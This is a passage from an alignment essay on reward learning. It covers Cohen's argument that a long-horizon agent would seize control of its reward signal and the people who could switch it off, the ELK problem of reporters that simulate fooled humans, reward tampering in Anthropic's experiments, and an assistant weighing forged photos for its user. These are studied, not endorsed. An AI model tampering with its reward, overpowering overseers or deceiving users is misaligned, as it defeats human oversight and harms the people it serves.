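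But the agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper marked 0.9 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, because its reward is whatever number arrives over the wire. An experiment can therefore refute the distal model but not the idea that reward comes from the signal itself. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent can never separate the message from what the message is about.

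An agent that accepts the proximal model and plans far ahead will want a high number in front of its camera for as long as possible. If it just put a sheet of paper there, people would notice and switch it off. Cohen argues that it should therefore take control of everything that could ever interfere with the camera, including people.

A small calculation shows why a long future makes the experiment attractive. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 a step by improving the world. The experiment costs it 0.1 if the distal model is right. If the proximal model is right, it can earn 1 a step afterward instead of 0.6. With N steps left and a probability p for the proximal model, the experiment pays off when

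0.4 · N · p > 0.1 · (1 − p)

With five steps left, p has to be above about 5%. With a million steps left, one in 4 million is enough.

The full argument makes six assumptions. The agent must generate hypotheses about its reward at least as well as people would, and it must plan rationally, which includes giving something up for information it can use later. It must lose little by experimenting. It must not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one. There must be some way for it to take lasting control of its reward, and it must be able to beat the people who try to stop it.

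How the tie breaks depends on that last assumption, which fails for some agents. For a chess program, the hypothesis that it gets reward for winning is much simpler than the hypothesis that it is on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and rewards it when the computer registers a win. The program would reject the second hypothesis, and could hardly test it through chess moves. An agent that works in the physical world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

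One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that telling the agent requires another signal, such as a button press. The proximal model can then still fit the data as "the number in front of the camera, unless someone presses the button." This version is slightly more complicated, and with enough such exceptions the agent might stop considering it. Cohen would like to see people investigate that possibility. If it worked, the extra data would have helped only by making one of two perfectly fitting hypotheses more complicated.

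Designers can also make other assumptions fail. An agent that counts only its next few rewards gains little from experiments, as the calculation shows. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst model that still fits its past fairly well, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad. This agent has no incentive to test what happens if it covers the camera.

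### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Cohen assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in 2022 that training with rewards doesn't generally produce agents like that. Turner's essay is mainly about policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a neural network to make actions that led to reward more likely.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network has been processing trash and cans just before each press, so the reward strengthens the computations that get trash into cans. The robot may later learn that the button delivers reward. But training has never strengthened a computation aimed at the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it.

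Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favors pursuing reward, pursuing the goal and pursuing red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people whose main aim is that. So Turner agrees that behavior in training leaves a tie between these aims, and breaks it with a claim about how rewards change a network.

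Cohen's reply concerns agents that keep learning what their goal is. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must use the first few rounds of each to learn what counts as success. It therefore has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor guide, because it is slow and can test a behavior only when real people try it. People haven't had time to evolve adaptations to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test behavior in situations that haven't happened yet.

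Turner and Cohen are partly describing different systems. Turner's robot learned what to do during training, while Cohen's agent is still learning what counts as success. An assistant that learns a new user's wishes from her reactions is somewhat like Cohen's agent. When she writes "Perfect, thanks," it has to treat the message as evidence of what she wants, and it could take the message itself to be the goal.

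In a later essay, Turner stands by the main argument but withdraws the 2022 assumption that a network has learned nothing about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Language models have already been trained on text about reward by then, so reinforcement learning could strengthen computations that aim at it. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't do this on its own, and cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step toward editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

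That is good evidence that this model rarely pursued its reward signal by editing code, but weaker evidence about what it was pursuing the rest of the time. Turner acknowledges that a system might also choose ordinary, useful actions because they bring reward, and that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, since different motives can produce identical behavior. Even when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X," the phrase might just mean "to do this well."

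In Turner's proposed test, which is a separating case, the system must choose between getting more reward with the task undone and finishing the task for no extra reward. For Turner's prediction, the system would count as a reward optimizer only if it took the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

### A diamond on camera

The second thought experiment is about a system that answers questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes video from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos and approve the plans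 that look good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or tampers with the camera will also look good.

To predict such a video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The designers add a reporter, a second output that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Because they can't check its answers about plans that would fool them, they train it on easier cases, in which a weaker AI operates the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope it will also answer the hard questions honestly.

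This training could produce two very different reporters. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are in the room. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

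| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a screen showing it | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are like the first two rows. Both reporters answer all of them correctly, so the training method can't tell them apart by their errors.

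This assumes that people never make mistakes. Suppose they misjudge 1% of 10,000 training cases and the human simulator reproduces their reasoning perfectly. The direct translator's answers then differ from 100 of their labels, while the human simulator's match all of them, so a few mistakes are enough for training to favor the wrong reporter.

Better labels help only to a limited extent. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case herself. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and she exploits the ninth, someone watching may check three others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will now make errors, but one that simulates a tireless observer who checks all 100 will avoid them. That second reporter will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. If AI assistants teach people more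 physics, training can produce a reporter that simulates these better-educated people.

### Penalties on size and speed

Since the labels don't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that does. The training method would minimize the number of errors plus the penalty, so if both reporters made the same number of errors, it would choose the one with the smaller penalty.

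Penalizing complexity might favor the direct translator over the human simulator, but that depends on the predictor. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, including how people draw conclusions from what they see. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but the size of these definitions varies with the predictor, while the size of the human model doesn't.

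Suppose the simulator always takes 100 million parameters, and the translator takes one for every ten variables in the predictor. The translator then needs fewer parameters than the simulator if the predictor has 100 million variables (10 million parameters), but more if it has 10 billion (1 billion parameters). Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that calculates with low-level physics. To work out how many people are in a room, the translator might have to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules and from molecules to solid bodies before it could count people.

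A penalty on computation time also favors the translator at first, because it can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason through the human model for every question. But lookups may be slow if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, and the training questions may be easy enough for the simulator to answer quickly. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because some, such as those about an encrypted message, could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

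Another proposal is to penalize a reporter for using results that the predictor calculates late. The simulator seems to need the predicted video, which comes last, whereas the translator can stop once it knows where the diamond is. This can fail if a thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the thief controls the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief has not yet decided whether to take it, so a reporter can finish sooner by answering what people will believe.

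The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. One family of proposals relied on continuity. Suppose a thief takes 1 second to put up a screen showing a film of the diamond on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's video. The world has barely changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator's answers barely change either. The human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe," so a penalty on sudden changes would seem to catch it.

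The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the stored text only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. The direct translator would then change its answers abruptly too, and the penalty would no longer favor it.

All these counterexamples are worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe even one plausible predictor for which it would fail. That standard makes sense if you want a method that will still work on much more powerful systems, but it doesn't show that training usually produces human simulators. A penalty that fails on a predictor that represents the world as fields and atoms might work well on the predictors people build.

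### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) express the vault problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how facts, observations, decisions and rewards affect one another. A fact is latent for someone who can't observe it directly. The designers can't make the reward depend directly on facts that are latent for them.

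An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the honest answer is also the truthful one for a sufficiently capable system that has enough information to know the answer. Rewarding truthful answers can therefore reward honesty, as long as somebody can tell which answers are truthful.

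In one of their examples, an engineer trains a system to say whether pieces of code are correct. Let Y be the fact (correct or not), D the system's answer and E the engineer's verdict. Two goals are possible:

- U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the system observes, and 0 otherwise
- Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

A system that pursues U is honest, while one that pursues Ũ is an evaluation simulator, a term that generalizes "human simulator" to any source of feedback.

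The theorem assumes that the engineer's verdicts are never wrong in training but would be wrong in some other circumstances, such as on code with unusually subtle bugs. It also assumes that, for all the designers know, the training strategy could produce any system that performs optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

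The proof considers a system that pursues Ũ perfectly in all circumstances. In training, the verdict always matches the most probable answer, so the same answers are best for both U and Ũ. The system therefore performs optimally by the designers' standard, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. When the code contains the subtle bugs, the system says "correct" because the engineer would, even though its own model of the code implies otherwise. Performance in training can't distinguish U from Ũ for essentially the same reason that, as shown earlier, someone who expects no mismatch makes the same choices for every w.

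A second theorem covers engineers who do make mistakes in training. If the mistakes are random and affect 10% of the labels, the true answer is still the most likely to match the label, so honest answers still earn the most reward on average. But if the engineer always approves code with one particular kind of bug, the system can learn this pattern, and the false answer is the most likely to earn reward for such code. Every system that performs optimally in training is then an evaluation simulator.

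The first theorem shows only that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely this is. Friedl and colleagues write in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior can guarantee honesty, but their proof also assumes indifference. A training algorithm could use only behavior and still reliably favor honest systems because of its inductive bias. The theorem would not apply to that algorithm, though its designers would need some way to know it had this bias.

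The proof also depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. If training could produce any system that performs optimally, and evaluation simulators do, then training could produce one. The proof is useful mainly because it shows that flawless feedback doesn't rule out evaluation simulators.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its designers describe the world with the same variables. This assumption leaves out the difficulty that made the direct translator so large, so the real problem is probably harder than the one in the theorem.

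### Which rule a trained model adopts

The theorem leaves inductive bias to break the tie, so we need experiments to find out how real models break it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, reduced its own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

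A good test score therefore fits at least two rules, a narrow one for cases like those in the test and a broader one about how to behave. The training material affected which rule the model's behavior outside the test resembled. Turner expects that training material can also push a model toward the wrong behavior, because one that has often read that smart AIs chase reward may come to act that way.

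These results don't show whether models tend to become direct translators or human simulators, because misbehaving in a fictional dilemma is different from telling someone what she would have believed anyway. A more direct experiment would be to train a model on questions where people's beliefs match the facts, then test it on questions that people would get wrong but the experimenter can answer correctly.

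### From machines to people

A direct translator would make it easier to find out what its user wants, though it wouldn't have that information itself. Suppose the dog owner asks her assistant about a cheap plan that includes forged photos. If the assistant is a direct translator, it answers that the dog would stay indoors. She then knows in advance that the photos would be false, so her choice is evidence of whether she wants outcomes or experiences. If the assistant is a human simulator, it gives the answer she would reach from the photos, that the dog gets its walks, and she'd choose the plan whichever she wanted.

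The proximal model also has a counterpart in inverse reinforcement learning. Cohen points out that a system that learns from records of human actions could conclude that people acted to get those actions recorded. For the dog owner, this would add a third hypothesis, that she books sitters so that the bookings will appear in the assistant's data. Her bookings fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the other two, though it seems far-fetched. Cohen thinks a system might start out giving it a lower probability than the proximal model of the box.

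The experiment with the sheet of paper doesn't apply to people, because its result depends on the agent being built so that its reward equals the number that arrives. Nobody has set the dog owner's reward this way, and we could learn no more about it from her delight at a week of forged photos than we could from the deceived daughter's contentment. If the assistant tells her about the forgery in advance, she may well turn it down, but the agent with the camera has no comparable way to learn that the box is what matters.

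Turner suspects that people would often choose the experience. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza over a pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. That sounds right, but people mostly buy pizza for the pleasure. Someone who would choose the pleasure there might still refuse a pleasant visit to her father if it meant he got worse care.

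The agent can also run its experiment on itself, whereas a system testing a person has to impose a mismatch on her or offer her one. Imposing one secretly would deceive her and teach the system nothing. An offer can be informative without deceiving her, but it has a drawback even if she refuses, because asking whether she would like forged photos tells her that the assistant can make them.

Say she now thinks any photo has a 10% chance of being a fake taken on a day without a walk. If her peace of mind is worth 10 when she is certain of the walk, and falls in proportion to her confidence, each genuine photo now gives her only 9. If she wants the dog walked, she has lost a reliable way to check on the sitter. The assistant would do less harm by offering her a dependable dog walker who never sends photos, because she already knows such people exist.

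## What priors can settle, and how to act on what they cannot

If asking a user about forged photos would do harm, an assistant has to start from a guess about what the user wants. This guess is its prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees any data. The source of the prior matters a lot here because the dog owner's bookings never change the odds between outcomes and experiences, whereas in most problems the data eventually outweigh a poor prior.

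When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. We might hope to break this tie the same way.

### Any reward can fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns the reward into behavior, including the person's reasoning and biases. An observer sees only the behavior. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behavior regardless.

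Some of the resulting explanations are absurd. All of these fit the dog owner's bookings perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an assistant serving her would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Makes the same bookings whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| To make exactly the bookings she makes | Picks the best option | Repeat her old bookings |
| Not to make the bookings she makes | Picks the worst option | Avoid every sitter she has chosen |

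They are also very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program containing a planner and a reward can generate the behavior by running the planner on the reward, so no explanation's program can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. The programs for the three explanations in the table are only slightly longer than that.

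Sensible explanations also have opposites that predict the same behavior. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns "she wants the dog walked and plans sensibly" into "she wants the dog kept indoors and plans as badly as she can". The negated explanation is only a few symbols longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify how much each bias affects each choice. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker because a brain produced the behavior, and the shortest program for the behavior might have to imitate that brain, including its beliefs and wants. The sensible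 explanation could then be about as short as the absurd ones. But a near tie would still give the system no reason to prefer the sensible explanation, and it would not rule out the evil twin.

More data can't fix this, even from separating cases. When the daughter picked the home with the night nurse eight times out of nine, the odds in favor of outcomes rose to 22 to 1 only because the calculation assumed her choices were noisily rational. If her planner is instead biased toward any home whose brochure mentions nurses, she would make the same choices while caring only about her visits.

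Without any assumption about the planner, a system can have very high regret, which is the difference between the reward its policy gets and the reward the best policy would have gotten. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever the system does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. For instance, suppose one of two plans is worth 1 and the other −1, and the system cannot tell which is which. Picking the wrong plan gives a regret of 2. Flipping a coin gives an average regret of 1, and no strategy can guarantee a lower average.

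But people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. One is that people don't systematically do the opposite of what they want, which rules out the evil twin. Hardly anyone would object to building that assumption into an assistant. The assumptions that would distinguish wanting outcomes from wanting experiences are more controversial.

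### Which reward is shorter to describe

Someone might refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because she has an outcome-based reward and reasons well, or because she has an experience-based reward and a bias toward the life she already has, which the surveys suggest is common. The bias adds almost nothing to the length of the second explanation, because a system that models people in general already needs it to explain why students keep whichever mug or chocolate bar a researcher hands them. So which explanation is shorter depends mostly on the two rewards.

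In a language whose basic terms refer to things in the world, the dog owner's possible rewards might be written like this:

- R_out = 10 if walked(dog)
- R_exp = 10 if believes(owner, walked(dog))

The experience-based reward is longer because it contains the whole outcome-based condition plus a reference to her beliefs. But suppose the basic terms of the language are colors and shapes on her phone screen. Then "a photo of a dog in a park" is fairly short, while "the dog was walked" needs a long description because it must also cover walks nobody photographed. If she wants to see the photos, her reward is now the shorter one.

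These differences matter a great deal because a simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of length. If the outcome-based reward is 30 bits shorter, the prior favors it by about a billion to one. A designer who picks the other language might get the same odds in favor of experiences. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

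In ordinary science, the choice of language eventually stops mattering because enough evidence outweighs it. A handicap of 30 bits is about 21 nats, and each of the night nurse choices supplied 0.33 nats of evidence, so about 63 of them would cancel it. Choices between homes where visits never mislead supply no evidence, so the handicap would last forever, and a programmer's choice of data format could decide whether an assistant forges photos.

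Simplicity is a bit stronger as an argument against the present-comfort explanation. The comfort of the father who buys life insurance depends on an outcome-based reward, so a description of his comfort has to include that reward and a rule for turning it into a feeling. In most languages, that's longer than a description of the reward alone. But this favors the outcome explanation only slightly, because the father does sleep better after signing, and a full model of him has to include the feeling whether or not it drives his choices. We also have no reason to expect natural selection to have produced minds with short descriptions.

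### Inferring some values from others

A richer prior could include how a person's values depend on one another. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that we can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although we've never seen them near one. We can tell because we know that people want to stay healthy and that scorpions sting. Many values depend on others in this way, so a system can infer them from values it has already learned.

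The proposal has a formula. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to the other outcomes the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Suppose catching the flu is worth −20 to someone who thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth 20 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 4 to her, entirely because it lowers her risk. A system that saw her get the shot and concluded that she enjoys being vaccinated would be wrong, and it would have no reason to tell her about other ways to avoid the flu.

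For the dog owner, though, the formula works equally well in both directions. If she wants outcomes, a walk is worth 10 in itself. If she wants photos, a walk is worth nothing in itself, but it gains a value of 9.5 if it leads to a photo 95% of the time and she gets no photos without a walk. Her bookings would look almost the same in either case.

The structure helps more when the system has a case from another part of the dog owner's life that separates outcomes from experiences. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy, wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, and can't give any reason why he hates pain. His chain of reasons ends in an experience, and someone who holds that people want only experiences has to say that every chain does. If the dog owner also pays for a night nurse for her father and will never hear about the nurse's work,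 at least one of her chains probably ends in an outcome, and there is less reason to assume that the one about her dog ends in a photo. This is still a guess, because she may want her father to be well and want a comedy only for the laughs, and what she wants for her dog could be like either.

### Rewards in the brain

A system might also look to psychology and neuroscience, where "reward" has a more specific meaning. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* considers whether AI systems should try to satisfy human reward functions in that sense, which are people's innate tendencies to treat certain stimuli as good or bad when they learn what to value. Food and some kinds of social contact are rewards of this sort, but ice cream, books and particular friends aren't, because people have to learn to value them.

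A life full of such rewards might be quite good. It would include friendship and knowledge if social rewards require real friends and if, as some psychologists think, making progress in learning is itself rewarding. But Butlin also sees reasons for pessimism. The brain produces its own reward signals from what it perceives, so electrical stimulation might produce a "high-reward" life too. If pleasure is the same as reward, the experience machine would score very highly. And the brain may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that fits the theory.

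Butlin treats the experience machine as a warning because many philosophers think life inside it would not be good. That is a judgment about what is good for people, and an assistant can't infer from it what its user wants. Even if Butlin's description of the brain is right, and a signal inside the user's head trained all her desires, it doesn't follow that she desires the signal.

The AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes develops this point in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He describes the brain as containing a planner with desires and a simple process that edits them. When something turns out better than expected, the process makes whatever the planner is thinking about more desirable. For example, a child eating her first candy expects a reward of 0 and gets 10. She's thinking about the candy, so she comes to desire candy. After a few more pieces, she expects 10 and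 gets 10, so the process stops editing her desires.

Years later, she learns that candy works by causing certain signals in her brain. She could predict the reward from the signals, but the candy already predicts it, so nothing makes her desire the signals. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". Timing has the same effect if the demon gives most of the credit to whatever comes just before the reward.

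This gives some support to outcome-based rewards. Children know about dogs long before they know about their own beliefs about dogs. When a dog licks a small child's face and she loves it, she's thinking about the dog, so her desire probably attaches to the dog. But Byrnes also suggests that the brain may tend to credit simple sensory cues, which could produce a desire for the sight of a happy dog. Byrnes expects nearly everyone to want pleasant feelings to some extent, alongside other things, which would make the reward mixed.

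In another essay, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to get addicted. The drugs would produce a large reward once taken, but people decide based on their current desires. This is good evidence that people don't simply pursue the brain's reward signal, but weaker evidence that they want outcomes, because someone who wanted only a lifetime of good experiences would also have a reason to avoid these drugs.

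One worry about Byrnes's account is that it needs desire to attach at just the right level. A very simple learner might be happy with a picture of candy, and a very clever one might go straight for the signals in its own brain, so the account has to explain why people end up in between. One answer is that pictures of candy don't taste of anything, so the simple learner is soon disappointed. And understanding how a drug works doesn't make anyone crave it, because the demon edits desires only after a surprise.

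That works for candy because the body can check whether sugar has arrived, but nothing in the dog owner's body can check whether the dog has been out. If she never suspects the photos are forged, they'll please her as much as real ones, and her brain will have no disappointment to learn from. Her desire for real walks would have to come from the concept she had in mind when the desire first formed, or from something evolution built in, as Sober and Wilson suggested for parents and their children. Either is plausible, so it seems reasonable to raise the probability of outcome-based rewards somewhat, but not to a billion to one.

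### What people write about being deceived

The dog owner's bookings contain no separating cases, but people often write about them. Novelists write about husbands who never find out about an affair, and readers ask advice columnists whether to tell a dying mother that her son is in prison. A language model trained on this writing can learn what people say about forged photos without offering any to its user. Writing also contains many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a system needs, such as which choices people regard as mistakes.

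There's some evidence that language models pick up preferences from text. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), about 3,000 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The human results weren't yet public, so the model couldn't have memorized them.

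A model can predict a person's choice better than another human can, even with no information about that person. If 80% of people prefer one story, a model that always picks the popular story will agree with a random person 80% of the time, while two random people will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The model does have to identify the popular story, and Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 did so for 86 to 92% of the pairs. It was also reasonably good at trade-offs. The amounts of income it would give up for a longer life, or to avoid hardship at work, were within 50% of the human estimates.

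The researchers randomly varied things like income, age at death and hardship at work. None of these separates what happened in a life from what the person believed about it. They could easily add a sentence to some of the stories, such as "Her husband had a second family, and she never found out." If people and models both gave up similar amounts of income to avoid that sentence, a system would have a much better reason to trust a model's answers about cases like the dog owner's.

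The existing tests on the experience machine are small. For *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a blogger asked five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, how they would answer a survey of philosophers if they had opinions. All five declined the machine, mostly because they preferred real experiences and relationships to simulated ones. Their unanimity isn't strong evidence of anything, because there's about a 41% chance that five students picked at random from the group that answered Nozick's original question would all have refused too.

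These refusals also aren't evidence of what the models themselves want. Byrnes notes that a model learns to imitate human text by predicting it, without any desire to imitate. Later training changes its answers, and companies have their own views about what a model should say. Imitation is fine when an assistant needs to know what people tend to say about the machine, because that job requires a human simulator.

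A bigger problem is that people disagree more than models do. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave the same survey to a range of leading models, which often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) asked seven models to answer as 277 particular philosophers, using details such as their specialties and where they got their PhDs. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones. The models tended to produce similar answers for all specialists in a field, and extra training on real survey answers didn't restore the variety.

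An assistant with a prior like this would be too slow to recognize an unusual user. Suppose 20% of users have experience-based rewards, but the assistant's prior is 5%. If one user's choices favor the experience hypothesis by 8 to 1, the assistant should assign a 67% probability to her wanting experiences, but it will assign 30%.

Text may also be biased on average, because writing that you'd rather know the truth requires no sacrifice and makes you look good. Abdel Haq and colleagues mention people who say that relationships matter more to them than income and then take the higher-paying job. Still, text seems to be the best source for this prior, because it's the only one discussed here that contains many people's judgments about the cases where the hypotheses differ. It mostly supports the hypothesis that people want outcomes.

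### When a means becomes an end

Rewarding the wrong thing even a little can turn out badly, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. A designer who still isn't sure would therefore be taking a risk by compromising on a reward function that mostly counts walks but gives a little credit for photos.

Their example has three states. The common state is worth 0, and a system that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability, ε, at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches a second state, which is useful only as a means and is worth −1. From there, it can stay put or move on to the third state, which is the end and is worth a large amount, M. After that, it returns to the common state.

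Say M is 100 and ε is 0.01. Out of every 102 steps, a system that always tries to move spends 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 a step, which is the best possible policy's reward. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 a step forever.

Now suppose the system mistakenly thinks that being at the means is worth 5, or a twentieth as much as the end:

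| | Always moves | Stays at the means |
|---|---|---|
| True reward per step | 0.97 | −1 |
| Reward per step as the system sees it | 1.03 | 5 |

The system stays at the means, which is the worst thing it could do. The end is worth 20 times as much, but the system can reach it only once every 102 steps, while it can collect 5 at every step by staying where it is. With these numbers, any credit above about 0.99 would keep it there.

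Marklund and colleagues define a "degree of conflation" for such errors. It is 0 when the system has the true reward and 1 when the system treats the value of a state, including everything the person expects to follow from it, as the reward for being there. In this example, a degree just over 0.02 is enough to produce the worst policy.

Reward learning can easily cause this. If someone compares two short clips and prefers the one that ends closer to the goal, the standard method assumes that she likes something in the clip itself. Marklund and colleagues discuss an earlier study of Atari games in which a system learned its reward from human feedback and then played *Montezuma's Revenge*. It climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. The therapist gets credit whenever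 a patient resists the urge for a minute, so it keeps asking for one-minute efforts and never cures anyone.

Our case is harder because the two hypotheses differ on which thing is the means. Suppose the daughter makes video calls to her father. If she wants him to be well, the calls are a means, because they let her check on his care. An assistant that slightly values calls for their own sake might arrange one cheerful call after another and never get him to a specialist. If she wants to see him looking well, his care is the means, and an assistant that slightly values care for its own sake might spend her savings on treatments that don't change how he looks on the calls.

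So a compromise isn't automatically the cautious choice. It does less damage when the end is easy to reach repeatedly, and Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for their three-state example. If she really has a mixed reward, both things are ends and both should get credit. The danger is giving credit to something she wants only as a means to something else.

### Choosing a plan without knowing the reward

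An assistant can avoid some of this trouble by keeping the two hypotheses separate and comparing how well each plan does under each one. Suppose the best honest sitter walks the dog on 80% of days and sends a photo each time. A day with a walk and a photo is worth 10 to the owner, and a day with neither is worth 0. The alternative plan is to skip the walks and forge a photo every day.

| Plan | Average day if she wants outcomes | Average day if she wants experiences |
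|---|---|---|
| Honest sitter | 8 | 8 |
| Forged photos | 0 | 10 |

If q is the probability that she wants experiences, forging is worth 10q on average and the honest sitter is worth 8 whatever she wants, so forging is better only if q is above 80%. The honest sitter does fairly well under both hypotheses because her experiences then match reality. Forging adds only 2, and only if she wants experiences, so the assistant would need to be quite sure that she does before choosing it.

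A mixed reward leads to a similar rule. Forging is then worth 10(1 − w), so it is the better choice only if w is below 0.2. If the assistant is unsure about w, only the average of w matters, and most of what we know about people suggests that this average is well above 0.2.

The calculation assumes that 10 means the same thing under both hypotheses. Suppose we double every number in the outcome column, so that the honest sitter is worth 16 there. Forging now wins only if

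10q > 8q + 16(1 − q)

which means that q has to be above 16/18, or about 89%. Doubling a reward changes nothing when it's the only one under consideration, but it changes the answer when we average it with another.

Fortunately, her ordinary choices give us a common scale. Both hypotheses have to predict the same odds for the same bookings. If β is the same in both, the difference between a day with a walk and a photo and a day with neither has to be the same too. That rules out the doubling. (The assumption about β is another normative assumption, since a person who wanted outcomes might just be a more careful chooser.)

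But this scale covers only the range of things she has chosen between. A capable assistant could forge photos more delightful than any real ones, with the dog racing along a beach at sunset. If she wants experiences, those photos might be worth 12 a day, or 20. We can't work out which from her bookings, because no sitter has ever offered anything like them. At 20, forging would be the better plan whenever q was above 40%. However, a dog that never gets out may fall ill, which could be far worse than an ordinary day without a walk. If that made the forging plan worth −30 under the outcome hypothesis, and it was still worth 10 under the experience hypothesis, forging would be better only if q was above 95%.

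An assistant with new abilities will often face options outside the old range. It should be especially suspicious of a plan that looks good only because the assistant gave an enormous score to an experience nobody has had, since a small error in extending the scale could account for the plan's whole advantage.

### What asking can add

The assistant could also ask her. If it thinks there's a 10% chance that she wants experiences, a perfectly reliable answer would raise the expected value of an average day from 8 to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2, a gain of only 0.2. But asking would also make her doubt every later photo, which could easily reduce the value of her day by more than that.

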